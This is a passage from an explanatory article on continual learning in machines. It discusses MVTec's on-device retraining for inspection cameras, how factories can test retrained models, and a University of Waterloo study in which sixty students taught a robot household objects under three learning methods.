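Scholz thinks a robot should arrive "with the attitude of a new colleague". Here Scholz concedes quite a lot to buyers who want finished machines, because a new colleague can already walk, pick things up and follow instructions, and needs teaching only about this job. A robot that had to spend an hour learning to walk, as DayDreamer's did, would not meet that standard.

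MVTec (2025), a German maker of machine-vision software, sells a narrower kind of learning. Factories use its HALCON software to sort parts and spot defects in camera images. The company added a feature called Continual Learning in November 2025 because inspection models stop working well when a factory installs new lights, moves a production line or changes supplier. Even slight differences in the colour or texture of a new supplier's parts can cause errors. Factories also need the models to recognise new products and new kinds of defect.

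According to MVTec, a user without much knowledge of machine vision can retrain the model with five to ten images. The training needs only an ordinary processor and, according to MVTec's *Newest features of HALCON 25.11*, can run on the inspection device itself. This is the clearest case of on-device learning among the commercial products covered here.

MVTec also says that the model continues to recognise what it learned originally. This is plausible, because the feature starts from MVTec's pretrained models and learns from a few images on a cheap processor, as a frozen network with stored prototypes could. MVTec doesn't say that it works this way. If it does, adding a category leaves the old prototypes unchanged, but the model can still put images in the new category that it used to put in an old one, as happened with the bad photo of the school-street sign.

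| | Reimagine Robotics | MVTec |
|---|---|---|
| What learns | Robot arms | Image classifier |
| Where the training runs | Not stated | On an ordinary processor, which can be in the inspection device |
| Who judges the result | The worker who teaches the robot | The user, with no separate approval described |
| What the company claims | A new behaviour to test in about 10 minutes | Retraining with 5 to 10 images, without forgetting |
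| Accuracy or success rate in the launch material | None | None |

Letting the person who teaches the machine also judge the result is less risky in a factory than on a road, because a wrong decision by an inspection camera usually means losing a part. The factory can also test a new model quickly, at least on good parts. If the model accepts 299 good parts in a row, the factory can be 95% confident that it wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of them, by the same arithmetic as for the household robot. At 20 parts a minute, that test takes about 15 minutes.

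Testing whether the model still catches defects is slower. If one part in 200 is defective, 299 defective parts would take about 50 hours to come down the line, and someone would have to find them all by other means. A careful factory therefore keeps a box of known bad parts and runs them past the camera after each retraining. The box won't contain examples of a defect that first appeared this morning, though that defect may be the reason for retraining.

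### Sixty people teach a robot

Companies demonstrate their products with people who know how to teach them. In *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues studied ordinary users. Sixty students at the University of Waterloo in Canada each taught household objects to a one-armed robot in five sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, spread over an average of 25 days.

In each session, the student put five objects on a table one at a time, typed a name for each on a tablet, and saved as many photos as they liked. The robot then trained on the photos. Afterwards the student put out objects, usually up to three, and asked the robot to find one. The robot pointed at it or reported that it couldn't find it. Students could test and reteach objects from any session. By the end, each had taught the robot 25 objects.

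The robot used a different learning method for each group of 20 students, without their knowledge. One method trained the network only on the latest session's photos. Another kept the network frozen and stored several prototypes for each object. A third stored every photo and retrained on all of them each time. The table gives the average share of requests the robot got right.

| Session | New photos only | Frozen network with prototypes | All photos so far |
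|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 53% | 59% |
| 2 | 29% | 54% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 54% | 48% |
| 4 | 24% | 53% | 46% |
| 5 | 26% | 55% | 51% |

The first method forgot old objects, as expected. It did worse than pointing at random, which would be right a third of the time with three objects on the table. The other two methods largely prevented forgetting but were still wrong about half the time, starting in the first session, when there was nothing to forget. So the robot also had trouble learning from only about four or five photos per object, chosen by a stranger. The accuracy figures depend partly on which objects each student decided to test, so small differences between the methods mean little.

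Experience programming robots made no significant difference to accuracy. With the method prone to forgetting, experienced students showed the robot an average of 11.5 photos per object in the last session, compared with 3.1 for the others, but their robots still forgot.

The names the students chose varied even more than the number of photos. They used 18 different names for a jar of honey, and at least 80% of them agreed on a name for only six of the 25 objects. Sixteen students gave the same name to different objects. For example, several taught "cup" for a green cup, then a red cup, then a mug. Thirteen gave one object several names. One called the red cup Mary and the glue Tom. Students who had chosen names like these had to ask the robot later which object they had meant.

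Most benchmarks for continual learning use tidy sets of photos with consistent labels, and Ayub and colleagues conclude that such tests are inadequate. A household robot needs to cope with an owner who uses "cup" for three different objects, perhaps by asking whether the new cup is the same as the old one. A developer can build in this general skill before delivery, even though what the robot learns with it is specific to one home.

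### What the students asked for

At the end, the researchers asked the students whether the robot should come already knowing a set of objects or whether users should teach it at home. In 29 responses, students wanted objects already installed, and in 11 they didn't. In another 15, they wanted to customise the installed set to their own needs. One student could make the same point more than once, so these are counts of responses, not people.

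A robot can arrive able to tell a cup from a fork and still let its owner teach it which cup is the favourite. The students' main complaint was that the robot was inaccurate or unreliable (92 mentions), and they also called it forgetful (28). In 23 responses they didn't want the robot for themselves, although many thought it could help older people (31) or people with disabilities (27).

This is thin evidence about buyers, and none of it concerns vehicles. The students were 18 to 37 years old, were paid $30 to take part and weren't buying anything. They had also just spent five sessions with a robot that made frequent mistakes, which would make most people wish it had known more at the start. Reimagine's customers are better evidence that some factories want to teach their own robots, but the launch reports don't show how many customers there are or whether they chose the robots over ready-programmed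 ones.

The students' robots also didn't improve in the way that someone who keeps a machine for years might hope. With prototypes, accuracy was 53% in the first session and 55% in the last. The robot knew more objects by the end but was no better at recognising them. Better recognition would have taken a better underlying network, which a manufacturer can train on data from many homes. Even Scholz, whose company sells teaching on the spot, hopes that lessons from each Reimagine deployment will make the next customer's faster and more reliable.

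Some buyers don't want a machine to improve after they install it. A factory that has spent a month checking an inspection camera may want it to behave in June exactly as it did in January, because better average performance won't make up for having to repeat the checks.

An improved network from the manufacturer can also undo the fitting, because it computes different numbers from the same photo and the prototypes the owner taught no longer match them. The robot therefore has to keep the original photos and recalculate the prototypes. For 25 objects with five photos each, at the size used for the road-sign network, the photos take up only about 3.5 megabytes. But they show the inside of someone's home, and nobody at the manufacturer can check whether the new network still distinguishes Tom from Mary.
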